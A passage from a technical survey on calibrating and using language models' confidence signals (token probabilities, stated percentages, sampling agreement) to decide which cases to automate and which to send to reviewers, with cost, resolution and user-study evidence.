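All of these methods improve stated confidence beyond the questions they trained on, but most of the precision does not carry over. Damani and colleagues' model still had an ECE of 0.21 on new datasets, which they call high. On those datasets it also sometimes gave high confidence to several different answers to the same question, although only one could be right.

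On the common-sense questions, the error didn't improve, but the AUROC rose from 0.543 to 0.639, so the stated confidence had become more useful for sorting correct answers from incorrect ones.

The Qwen2.5-7B row shows that a proof about the loss does not guarantee calibration in practice. The loss is provably lowest when the stated confidence is accurate, yet after training the model was still off by 0.42 on the same dataset it trained on. According to the paper, calibration in practice also depends on the data, the model's architecture and the course of training.

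A customer who can't train a closed model can train an open-weight model to rate the closed model's answers. *ConfTuner* trained Llama to rate GPT-4o's answers. Llama's ratings had an average ECE of 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. Their AUROC was only slightly higher, at 0.628 compared with 0.595, so the better-calibrated ratings were still poor at identifying wrong answers.

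### Scores that reward "I don't know"

The confidence a model is trained to state also depends on how developers choose between versions of the model, and most benchmarks count only right answers. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a *Nature* paper mainly by OpenAI researchers, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that counting only right answers rewards guessing at every stage of development. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy is still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer.

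One proposal is to subtract points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the prompt. A right answer scores 1, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. Answering then scores more on average than declining exactly when the chance of being right is above $t$. With $t = 0.75$, the penalty is 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 on average, and one with a 60% chance scores 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6.

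This scheme is closely related to the rewards that resist hacking. Suppose a model takes many such tests, each with its own $t$, and answers only when $t$ is below its stated confidence. Tan and colleagues prove that the rewards meeting their conditions are exactly the weighted averages of such tests, apart from constants added to the two rewards. Equal weights give the rewards $c$ and $c + \ln(1-c)$ above. Weights of $2(1-t)$, which favour tests with mild penalties, give the Brier reward with $k = 1$. A stated confidence can therefore be seen as an answer to many users, each with a different tolerance for error.

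Kalai and colleagues tested stated penalties for wrong answers on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, without any training. All four declined more often as the penalty rose. With a penalty of 1, stating it raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But with penalties of 3 and 9, the models still answered far too often, and all four scored below zero, worse than if they had declined every question. An operator can therefore use a prompt to make a model more cautious, but shouldn't expect an instruction such as "answer only if you are 90% sure" to produce answers that are right 90% of the time.

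Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, objects that penalties of this kind ignore how a model divides its uncertainty. Suppose two models decline a question. One gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.51 and a particular wrong answer 0.49, and the other gives "I don't know" 0.95. Both get the same score, although the first nearly gave the wrong answer. The objection seems right, but telling the two models apart takes token probabilities or many samples.

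Stated confidence is also ambiguous when a model can decline to decide. If a claim lacks a document that the decision depends on, the model could write "not enough information" with 100% confidence, or guess a decision with confidence near 0. Tan and colleagues leave open which reply training should encourage. The first would pass any confidence threshold and go out automatically, while the second would go to a reviewer. An operator should therefore handle "not enough information" replies separately, before comparing any confidence with the threshold.

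### Where a good reward stops helping

With enough examples and a reward that meets the conditions, training nearly solves overconfidence in stated numbers when a program can check the answers and the tasks are close to the training data. The case that it does so outside those limits is much weaker.

All of these training methods require each answer to be marked right or wrong. The researchers did this by matching strings, checking mathematical equality or, in Bani-Harouni and colleagues' trivia experiment, counting an answer as right if it shared enough words with the reference answer. A proper scoring rule rewards the model for accurately predicting that mark. If a checker passes every right answer and 10% of wrong ones, a model that is right 60% of the time does best by stating 0.64. The researchers suggest that other language models, or reward models trained on people's preferences, could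 mark answers that no program can check, which would extend the method to essays, legal advice and medical notes. But if the judge favored fluent, detailed replies, the model would learn to state high confidence in them even when they were wrong, because its confidence would be calibrated to the judge's approval.

For insurance claims, reviewers' past decisions can serve as labels for training stated confidence, but the model then learns to predict what the reviewers would decide, including their mistakes. When an agent does something like delete a file, nobody may find out for weeks whether it was a mistake.

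The guarantee also assumes that nothing else rewards the number, and preference training may do so. Suppose that, on top of the Brier reward with $k = 1$, training pays a small bonus $bc$ because people prefer confident replies. The part of the average reward that depends on the number is then

$$-(c-p)^2 + bc$$

and it is highest at $c = p + b/2$. With $b = 0.2$, every stated number is 0.10 too high, up to a limit of 1. If this were all, an operator with labelled cases could correct it, though answers with true chances between 0.90 and 1 would all be stated as 1 and couldn't be told apart. But the bonus may depend on the user. If people want reassurance in some conversations and not in others, the same true chance of 0.72 comes out as 0.82 in one conversation and 0.72 in another. A threshold of 0.80 lets the first pass and stops the second, and no single correction fixes both.

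This is a calculation, not an experiment, but there is some evidence for such a bonus. Leng and colleagues, cited by Bani-Harouni and colleagues, reported that the tendency of reward models to favour confident replies, mentioned earlier, extends to stated confidence. They proposed two adjustments that make the reward model favour confidence only when the answer is right. In Bani-Harouni and colleagues' comparison on trivia questions, neither adjustment changed calibration much. The ECE was 0.326 and 0.361 with the two adjustments and 0.346 for the starting model, and both adjustments made the ranking worse.

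There is also evidence that the context of a conversation can change stated confidence without further training. In the experiments by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues described earlier, models stated lower confidence in an answer when it appeared in the user's message than when it appeared as their own reply. In Kalai and colleagues' results, a sentence about penalties changed whether a model committed to an answer at all. That change is desirable, since the model was told the stakes, but it suggests that other sentences about what the user wants could also change the model's confidence, including ones unrelated to whether the answer is right.

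The main experiments in the training studies above use neutral questions, with no user who insists on an answer, hints at a preferred one or pushes back. They therefore don't show whether stated confidence stays accurate when, for example, a claimant writes that the case is urgent and obviously valid. Rewarding accuracy on such prompts as well should help, but only for the kinds of pressure a developer thought to include. This limitation is one reason some people would rather keep a signal used for monitoring out of training altogether.

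An operator can test for the problem with little effort and no labelled cases. The operator gives the model a few hundred past claims with its decisions and asks for its confidence in each decision twice, once with the original claim and once with an added sentence that expresses a wish but contains no information about the claim. Any systematic difference between the two numbers is the effect of the wish. If the difference is large enough to move many claims across the threshold, the operator can leave the claimant's words out of the prompt that asks for confidence, or at least out of the part that asks for it.

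## What each signal costs and how finely it can be thresholded

Token scores require no extra computation and offer many possible thresholds, though most of their values are close to 1. Stated confidence requires little extra computation, but it comes in a handful of round numbers, which leaves few thresholds to choose from. An operator without token probabilities can build a finer score by calling the model several times, but this sometimes improves the ranking and sometimes worsens it.

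### Calls, tokens and waiting time

Token probabilities come with the answer, while stated confidence needs a line in the prompt and a few more tokens in the reply. Three main methods use several calls. Agreement sampling, which Tian and colleagues used, repeats the question and uses the share of replies that give the most common answer as the confidence. Paraphrasing asks the question in, say, ten wordings and combines the stated confidences. Sub-questions split the decision into narrower yes-or-no questions, and a formula fitted on labelled cases combines the answers.

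*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* counted the input and output tokens that several methods used to classify short texts with Qwen3-32B, compared with a prompt that asks only for the label. The row on paraphrases and sub-questions comes from Sun and colleagues, who counted only calls. Neither study measured waiting time, so the last column follows from the order in which the calls have to run.

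| Method | Calls | Tokens | Tokens with reasoning on | Added waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token score | 1 | 1.0× | 1.0× | None |
| Stated confidence, with the answer | 1 | 1.7× | 1.2× | A few tokens |
| Two guesses, each with a confidence | 1 | 2.3× | 1.6× | A few more tokens |
| Agreement among four samples | 4 | 4.0× | 4.1× | Little if run in parallel |
| Stated confidence averaged over four samples | 4 | 6.8× | 4.9× | Little if run in parallel |
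| Ten paraphrases or sub-questions | 10 | Not counted | Not counted | Little if run in parallel |

The 1.7× for stated confidence looks high because the texts were short and the plain reply was a single label. For a 3,000-token insurance claim, an instruction asking for a confidence number and the number itself might take 30 tokens together, which adds 1%. Four samples would still cost about four times as much as one.

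Sampling several answers can cost little money. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues, 2026) puts the May 2026 price of ten step-by-step answers to a hard exam question at between 1.7 cents with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 9.1 cents with Claude Sonnet 4.6, depending on the model and the exam. At those prices, ten samples for each of 1,000 claims would cost $17 to $91, which is probably less than paying staff to review a few dozen of them. Cost matters more when each decision is worth very little, as in moderating millions of posts.

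Compute also matters for agents because they make many decisions per task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) estimates that stated confidence takes the same compute as a normal run, while drawing $k$ samples takes $k$ times as much. An agent that takes 50 steps and samples each step ten times makes 500 calls instead of 50.

Some operators ask for the confidence in a second call, after the answer. Boubnovski Martell and colleagues did this by showing the model its own reasoning and asking for a whole number from 0 to 100. At the prices they used, input tokens cost a fifth or a sixth as much as output tokens, so a second call that takes a long answer as input and outputs one number costs roughly a fifth as much as the first.

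The second call should also be quick, since a model reads much faster than it writes. The best available timing evidence is indirect. In *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B took an average of 12.79 seconds to write a reply on one graphics processor. Twenty extra passes through the model with slightly altered inputs added only about 0.90 seconds, though this method needs access to the model's internals. Ten full replies would take about two minutes if written one after another, or about as long as the slowest reply if run in parallel.

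### How many thresholds a score allows

If a score takes $V$ distinct values, an operator has at most $V$ thresholds that give different results, because cases with the same score pass or fail together. If the software offers only $K$ thresholds, the limit is the smaller of $V$ and $K$. This limit is the score's resolution, and recalibration can't raise it.

Sun and colleagues measured resolution for nine models on three sets of yes-or-no questions: general knowledge, biomedical research, and whether one sentence follows from another (the MNLI dataset). Their results cover 25 of the 27 combinations of model and question set, because the models' replies in the other two were unreadable. They treated a confident "no" and an equally confident "yes" as the same level, since an operator would automate both.

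Stated confidence ranked cases well, with an average area under the precision-recall curve of 0.80, rescaled so that 0 is random and 1 is perfect. But it had only 1 to 13 levels per combination, with a median of 6, and typically 58% of cases shared the most common level. On MNLI, GPT-4o mini's stated confidence had 2 levels. A score built from ten sub-questions had 228 levels for the same model and task, on a test set of only 300 cases, and ranked the cases about equally well (0.966 compared with 0.963, before rescaling). GPT-5 nano stated the same confidence for every case on all three datasets, and the sub-questions didn't help that model either.

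In the 1,000-claim example, suppose the office has reviewers for exactly 300 claims and wants to automate the other 700. The stated scores were 0.90 for 500 claims, 0.80 for 300 and 0.55 for 200, so no threshold automates exactly 700. A threshold of 0.85 or 0.90 automates 500 claims, and lowering it to 0.80 automates 800.

| Rule | Automated | Errors among them | Sent to reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
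| Threshold 0.90 | 500 | 50 | 500 |
| Threshold 0.80 | 800 | 110 | 200 |
| Draw lots among the 300 claims at 0.80 | 700 | about 90 | 300 |
| Finer score that partly sorts those 300 | 700 | 75 | 300 |

The office can reach its 70% by passing 200 of the 300 tied claims at random. The 300 claims contain 60 errors, so about 40 errors go through. The last row assumes a finer score that selects 200 claims with only 25 errors. The gain comes from the information in the score, not from the number of values. Sun and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to stated scores, which breaks the ties without adding information. Coverage stayed the same in 17 of the 18 combinations they tried.

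Asking the model for more digits doesn't work either. When Sun and colleagues asked for three decimals, the ranking got worse in all six combinations they tried, in one case from 0.936 to 0.580.

Newer models also round heavily. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for a whole number from 0 to 100. The models used 15 to 28 different numbers, more than in Sun and colleagues' data, but the three most common covered 78% to 92% of the answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 for 68% of its answers, and 21% of those were wrong. If it behaved this way on the insurer's claims, no threshold would meet a 10% limit on risk, because even accepting only the answers scored 100 would exceed it.

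Dai and Wang found that a scale from 0 to 20 worked better than one from 0 to 100. They measured how much of what a model could know about its own errors shows up in its stated confidence, with 1 meaning all of it. Switching to the 0 to 20 scale raised GPT-5.2 from 0.92 to 0.95 and Llama 4 Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89. The change needs no extra resources, so it is worth trying, though it limits the score to 21 levels and mainly improves the ranking. A scale from 0 to 5 was the worst for every model. In machine translation, *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) found that models asked for a number used at most 11 levels, compared with 6 on a rating scale in words.

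Agreement sampling has the same problem. On a yes-or-no decision with ten samples, the majority can have 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 or 10 votes. That gives six levels, the same as the median for stated confidence, but takes ten times as many calls.

### Token scores that crowd near 1

Token scores can take many values, but most scores are nearly identical. Sun and colleagues could obtain token probabilities for only two of their nine models, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o mini. Between 65% and 94% of the scores were above 0.99.

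Software with a fixed set of thresholds may be unable to separate scores that are very close to 1. Sun and colleagues used 200 equally spaced thresholds from 0 to 1, about 0.005 apart. Claims scoring 0.999 and 0.9999 are both above 0.995, the highest threshold below 1, so no setting separates them, although their scores correspond to odds of being right of 999 to 1 and 9,999 to 1. Temperature scaling with $T = 4$ takes the fourth root of the odds, which gives 5.6 to 1 and 10 to 1, or scores of 0.85 and 0.91, which a threshold of 0.88 can separate.

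With risk limited to 5%, temperature scaling raised GPT-4o mini's coverage on this menu from between 0% and 5% to between 63% and 75%, depending on the dataset, without another call to the model. Scaling doesn't change the order of the cases, so an operator who stores the scores at full precision and can set any threshold gains no coverage from it. That operator can sort the day's claims by score and pass the top 700. Coverage is lost when a database or dashboard rounds the scores to two decimals, so it is worth checking what the software stores before concluding that a token score is useless.

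This evidence covers two models answering yes-or-no questions without reasoning first. Scores taken after a chain of reasoning are even closer to 1, and spreading them out won't help if the remaining differences between them are noise.

### Weighting the stated digits by their probabilities

A model that writes "95" may have been close to writing "85", and the plain stated score ignores this. The paper with the token counts proposes a hybrid that uses it. For a two-digit number, the score is the average over the digits the model could have written, weighted by their probabilities:

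$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d\,P(\text{tens digit} = d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(\text{units digit} = d)$$

Suppose the model writes "95" for two claims. For the first, the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.8 and 8 with probability 0.2. For the second, it is 9 with probability 0.99 and 8 with probability 0.01. For both, the units digit is 5 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, which contributes 4.5 to the score. The hybrid scores are 92.5 and 94.4, so an operator can tell the claims apart.

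On a set of film reviews, Qwen3-32B stated only eight different confidence values, and it gave exactly 95% for more than half of the reviews. An operator who wanted at least 98% accuracy had to reject 39.7% of the reviews, because the next threshold down rejected 23.6% and gave 97.9% accuracy. The hybrid took 630 different values and reached 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1%. For every 1,000 such cases, reviewers would get 281 instead of 397.

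Across four datasets, the hybrid's area under the accuracy-rejection curve was 0.736, compared with 0.713 for plain stated confidence. Its AUROC was only slightly higher (0.670 against 0.661) and its ECE was nearly the same, so most of the benefit comes from finer thresholds. Like plain stated confidence, the hybrid needs one call and 1.7× tokens. Averaging stated confidence over four samples did about as well (0.734) but used 6.8× tokens instead of 1.7×.

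The method needs token probabilities, so most customers of the strongest closed models can't use it. The formula can't represent "100", which was Gemini 3.1 Pro's most common answer in Dai and Wang's test, so the prompt should ask for a number up to 99. The formula also assumes that the model writes each digit as a separate token and that the two digits are independent, which is only roughly true. The researchers tested the method on one model because token probabilities weren't available for Claude, the other model in their study.

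### How drawing the curve changed the winner

A score with eight values gives only eight real points on the accuracy-rejection curve, and someone has to decide how to connect them. One way is to draw straight lines between the points. The other is to draw steps, so that accuracy stays the same until the next threshold. For Qwen3-32B, the choice reversed much of the order:

| Method | Area with straight lines | Area with steps |
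|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four samples | 0.808 | 0.683 |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 |
| Two guesses, each with a confidence | 0.757 | 0.731 |
| Stated confidence averaged over four samples | 0.741 | 0.734 |
| Token score | 0.723 | 0.723 |

Agreement sampling went from best to worst. The token score's 1.0-point lead over stated confidence, mentioned earlier, holds only with steps. With straight lines, stated confidence was 3.5 points ahead. The token score didn't change because its points are close together.

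Much of the distortion comes from the end of the curve, where accuracy is set to 100% by convention because the operator has rejected everything. In the insurance example, the stated score's best threshold leaves 500 claims that are 90% right. A straight line from there to the end rises from 90% to 100%, although no threshold achieves the accuracies in between. Rejecting some of the 500 tied claims at random wouldn't achieve them either, because accuracy would stay at 90% on average. The effect is largest for scores that tie many cases at the top value. If four samples agree on 90% of the cases and 70% of those are right, the straight line averages 85% over a range where the operator can't do better than 70%.

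The researchers call steps the correct method. That is true for an operator who uses fixed thresholds, but steps slightly understate the area for one who is willing to draw lots. For the stated score in the insurance example, the area is 0.906 with straight lines, 0.869 with steps and 0.879 with lots. For an operator who draws lots, steps are therefore about 0.01 too low and straight lines nearly 0.03 too high, so steps are the better default. The researchers also found straight lines in the published code of several earlier studies, whose results probably overstate how well stated confidence and agreement sampling perform compared with token scores.

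### Where extra calls help

More calls reliably give more thresholds but don't reliably improve the ranking. Sun and colleagues combined ten paraphrased prompts, or ten sub-questions, with weights fitted on labelled cases. Paraphrases ranked cases better than a single stated confidence in 9 of the 25 combinations, and sub-questions did in 4. The gains went mostly to weak models, and the researchers recommend extra calls for models below about 85% accuracy. For Llama 3.1 8B on MNLI, which was right on 66% of cases, paraphrases raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.799 to 0.952. Above roughly 90% accuracy, they report an average loss of 0.048.

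In the eight combinations of model and dataset with accuracy above 90%, paraphrases changed the area by an average of only +0.004, while sub-questions lowered it by 0.078. The harm to strong models therefore seems to come from the hand-written sub-questions. With GPT-4.1 mini on the biomedical questions, for example, sub-questions lowered the area from 0.953 to 0.667, while paraphrases gave 0.960. The three weak models that gained clearly from paraphrases all did so on MNLI, and weak models gained nothing on the other two datasets. An operator with a weak model should therefore test paraphrases on its own cases before paying for ten calls.

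On MNLI, an unweighted average of the answers to the sub-questions gave an area of 0.462, worse than random, because a "yes" counts for the answer on some sub-questions and against it on others. Fitted weights raised the area to 0.912. The main reason to use sub-questions despite their weaker ranking is that reviewers can read them.

For reasoning models, where each sample is another full chain of thought, a combination of two signals makes better use of a few calls than many samples of one. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open-weight models on 17 tasks. Their combined score is the plain average of two numbers: the share of samples that agree, and the average confidence stated in the samples that gave the majority answer. Suppose two samples both answer B with a confidence of 0.90. The combined score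 is 0.95. If one of them answers C instead, the share drops to 0.5 and the score to 0.70, even if both samples still state 0.90. These are the average AUROCs:

| Tasks | Stated, 1 sample | Stated, 8 samples | Agreement, 8 samples | Combined, 2 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 |
| Other sciences | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 |
| Humanities and other subjects | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 |

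Two samples with both signals beat eight samples of either signal alone, at a quarter of the cost. Increasing the combined samples from two to eight added another 0.042 in mathematics but only about 0.02 elsewhere. Two combined samples look like the best value for an operator who has to use a closed reasoning model, but the largest model tested had about 30 billion parameters, and nobody seems to have repeated the test with the strongest closed models.

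More elaborate methods can do better still. Boubnovski Martell and colleagues combine the stated confidence with a score for how close the text near the end of the model's reasoning is to each candidate answer and a score for whether another model proposes the right answer. With four samples, their system had a median AUROC of 0.78 on multiple-choice exams, compared with 0.71 for agreement among eight samples, and it cost about half as much as ten samples. But it involves several models and fitted weights, and it needs the text of the reasoning, which some providers hide.

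Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, observe that a model may accept any claim it knows little about. It might give 60% confidence to an actor being born in 1980 and also 60% to his being born in 1990. Their method asks about several rival answers separately and divides each confidence by the total, which here gives 50% for each year. It then averages the result with the share of samples that agree. On trivia questions with Qwen3-8B, the method reached an AUROC of 0.879 with ten calls, compared with 0.785 for agreement among ten samples. Agreement among 100 samples still scored lower than the method did with ten calls.

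That version uses token probabilities to find the rival answers and to score them. When Wang and Stengel-Eskin replaced those steps with text-only prompts, the method ranked answers worse than plain agreement did. On a set of hard factual questions, GPT-4.1 had an AUROC of 0.605 with the text-only method and 0.750 with agreement, although the text-only scores were better calibrated. The token score of GPT-4.1's answer, which takes a single call, had an AUROC of 0.800.

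## What users and reviewers make of each signal

Software only compares a confidence score with a threshold, but people have to interpret it. An end user decides whether to rely on an answer, a reviewer decides how closely to check an escalated case, and an auditor may have to explain a decision months later. What each can do with the score depends on its form:

| Reader | Token score | Stated percentage | Hedge such as "probably" |
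|---|---|---|---|
| End user | Rarely sees it | Reads it easily, but may mistake what it is a percentage of | Understands it roughly, without instructions |
| Reviewer | Can sort a queue finely, but the raw value may mislead | Can sort a queue into a few groups | Can only tell doubtful cases from the rest |
| Auditor | Can recompute it from the stored prompt and weights | Can read it in the log, but not trace it | Has to guess what probability it stood for |

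Most experiments have been on members of the public, so the evidence is much stronger for end users than for reviewers and auditors.

### What people infer from a model's wording

Most chat replies come without a score, so users judge them by the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this works with 301 people. Each participant read a model's answers and explanations for 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with token scores for the same answers.

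The token scores of the three models had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78. The 122 participants who read the models' ordinary explanations reached only 0.59 to 0.60, slightly better than chance. Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions. The choice of questions may exaggerate this overestimate, because the researchers deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, and the two models in that part got only about half of them right. But a general overestimate doesn't explain why people were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

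Participants trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a single sentence with the answer and a hedge. The long explanations did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones, as their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence. Participants who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly did no better than the others.

Hedges had a strong effect on participants, who gave an answer a lower probability when its explanation opened with "I am not sure" instead of "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested whether this leads to better decisions. They gave 404 people eight hard yes-or-no medical questions, and most participants also saw answers from an AI system that was right on four of them. Accuracy was 74.2% without the AI, 63.9% with plain AI answers, and 72.8% when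 half the AI answers carried a first-person hedge. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" gave 67.9%, which wasn't a significant improvement over plain answers.

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was wrong. It helped by making people more careful with a system that was wrong half the time:

| Answers people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
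|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| Plain answers, no hedges in the group | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| Plain answers, first-person hedge group | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| Hedged answers, first-person hedge group | 89.2% | 52.0% |

Within the last group, hedges lowered people's accuracy by 3.0 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 when the AI was wrong. At those rates, hedging at random helps only if the AI is right less than about 74% of the time. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, people would get 87.3% of the questions right with plain answers, 85.5% with hedged answers, and 88.2% if only the wrong answers were hedged. This is a rough calculation from an exploratory analysis, and people may treat a more reliable system differently. Still, the experiment is weak evidence for adding hedges to a system that is usually right.

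First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system, with an average rating of 2.91 out of 5 compared with 3.25 for plain answers. This gives companies a commercial reason to leave these hedges out.

### Percentages and shaded words

Numbers haven't clearly done better than words. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 192 people, again using eight hard medical questions and an AI that was right on half. One group saw a stated percentage for the whole answer, another saw a diagram of the argument with a stated percentage for each step, and a third saw each word shaded according to its token probability.

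| Display | Agreed with the AI | Accuracy | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence shown | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Stated percentage, whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Stated percentage, each step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Token probability, each word | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

None of the displays significantly changed people's accuracy. The shaded words made people agree with the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Both kinds of stated percentage made people less sure of their own answers.

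The percentages on each step had a more worrying effect, because people seem to have relied on them instead of checking. People who saw them clicked a source link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for people who saw no confidence information, and they searched the web less.

The experiment can't show whether token scores are worse for users than stated ones, because it displayed each signal differently. Shading is an odd way to show doubt about facts, since many words have a low probability only because the model could have phrased the sentence differently. With 48 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

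People may disagree about what a confidence percentage means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the reply that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer. Several switched between meanings during their interview.

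The same researchers then ran an experiment with 5,151 people, using questions about gardening, maths and medicine. Displaying confidence or sources slightly changed how people saw the chatbot, but these effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of the medical answers whichever display they saw. The experiment measured perceptions, which may not predict what people do. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that shows the evidence for each claim. Its 26 participants trusted the model less than with an ordinary interface, but they didn't rely on it significantly less.

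In the experiments on end users, showing confidence improved decisions only when the AI was wrong half the time and its first-person hedges made people wary of it. These people still did no better than people without the AI.

### When the wording and the scores disagree

A model's text can sound certain even when its token scores are low. In an example Steyvers and colleagues use to illustrate their method, an answer has a token score of 0.46, but a reader of the model's explanation puts the answer's chance of being right at 0.95. Yona, Aharoni and Geva's *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) raised the general question, and *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) concluded that models systematically fail to represent their uncertainty, which leads people to rely on wrong answers.

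One simple way to measure the mismatch for a single answer is

$$\text{gap} = |d - q|$$

where $d$ is the probability that a reader takes from the wording and $q$ is the share of repeated runs that give the same answer. Take the earlier model that answers B in seven runs out of ten. "The answer is B" suggests a probability near 1, so the gap is about 0.3. "Probably B", if readers take it to mean 70%, has no gap.

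Wording can be faithful in this sense without being calibrated. A model that flatly states the same wrong date in every run has a gap of zero between its wording and its confidence. The gap also depends on which score represents that confidence. The token score of a reasoning model's final answer is usually near 1, so by that score flat statements would nearly always count as faithful. Agreement among repeated runs is therefore the better measure for such models.

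Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why explanations sound too sure. Preference training may favour convincing explanations, or a model may write whatever text fits the answer it has already given. Their procedure may also have contributed, because the software picked the most likely answer and then told the model to explain it, which gave the model little reason to express doubt.

They also simulated a remedy in which the token score determines the hedge. If the score is below a lower cut-off, the explanation describes the model as not sure; between the two cut-offs, as somewhat sure; and above the upper one, as sure. People in the study saw hedges assigned without regard to the token score, and the researchers simulated the rule by keeping only the cases where the hedge happened to match it. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and separated right answers from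 wrong ones better for all three models.

However, their own answers to the exam questions didn't improve. In 82% of cases across the exam experiments, participants gave the model's answer. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help someone who has no better source. A user who can look things up or ask an expert could benefit more, but the experiment didn't test that.

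An operator with access to token probabilities can use the same rule, preferably after recalibrating the score. Ratings by people are a better basis for matching phrases to probabilities than the model's own judgment, since *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) reports that models and people differ in how they quantify such phrases. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) had a language model write many versions of the same answer at different levels of confidence and had people annotate them. Training may eventually make the rule unnecessary. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports some success in teaching models to express uncertainty faithfully.

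### What a reviewer needs on the screen

Reviewers see only the cases that the score has marked as doubtful, so a raw score can mislead them badly. In the insurance example, a token-probability threshold of 0.95 sends them the 200 claims that scored 0.90, and the AI's decision is wrong on 130 of them. If the screen shows "AI confidence: 90%" beside each claim, a reviewer who believes it will approve most of those decisions. Temperature scaling would lower the figure only to 75%, so the operator should instead show the accuracy measured on past claims with the same score, which is 35% here.

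It is less clear whether reviewers should see the AI's answer at all. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 items that went to people because the AI's confidence was low. The AI was right on 46 and wrong on 76. Top-2 assistance, which offered people model answers, raised their accuracy over the baseline by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right. Where the AI was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and wasn't statistically significant.

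The researchers take this difference as a sign of overreliance. That seems slightly harsh, because people didn't do worse on the items the AI got wrong, and they gained about 10 points on average over all 122 items. But reviewers are there for those wrong items, which made up 62% of the queue. The same imbalance didn't appear when people answered smaller sub-questions without seeing the model's answers.

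Quick access to the evidence may help reviewers more than a better confidence display. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers using the full reference document, passages a search tool had picked from it, or another model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. People worked faster with the passages than with the full document, and about as accurately. They were also fast with the explanations, but they relied too much on the AI and became less accurate, especially when the answers were long.

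### Where the number came from

Many people consider stated confidence the interpretable signal because anyone can read "85%". Villavicencio and colleagues chose stated scores for the steps in their diagram partly because users in their pilot studies found them easier to interpret. But software can also show a token score as a percentage, so ease of reading depends mostly on the display. An auditor still can't tell from an easily read score why one claim got 85% and another got 60%.

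A stated confidence number doesn't show a reviewer why the model chose it. When collecting numeric ratings, Kumaran instructed the model not to write any reasoning beside the number. The activation experiments described earlier suggest that the number comes from a separate evaluation inside the model, which an ordinary log doesn't record. An auditor could ask the model for its reasons afterwards, but the model might give reasons it didn't use when it produced the number.

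A token score is harder to read than stated confidence but has a more exact meaning. If the operator stored the prompt, the answer and the exact version of an open-weight model, an auditor can recompute the score and check it against the log. The score shows how likely the model was to write the answer, but not why.

Sun and colleagues try to supply the missing reasons with sub-questions. Each sub-question has a name, a score and a short written reason, and an auditor can multiply the score by its fitted weight to see how much the sub-question contributed. Their paper works through two cases in which GPT-4o mini had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In both, its stated confidence that the sentence doesn't follow was 0.85. The table shows five of the ten sub-questions, and a negative contribution counts towards "it follows".

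| Sub-question | Weight | Case A: score | Case A: contribution | Case B: score | Case B: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `semantic_entail` | −2.71 | 0.90 | −2.44 | 0.90 | −2.44 |
| `lexical_overlap` | −2.60 | 0.75 | −1.95 | 0.50 | −1.30 |
| `negation_flip` | −2.29 | 1.00 | −2.29 | 0.90 | −2.06 |
| `subsequence` | −1.21 | 0.80 | −0.97 | 0.90 | −1.09 |
| `quantifier_mismatch` | +1.63 | 0.90 | +1.47 | 0.90 | +1.47 |

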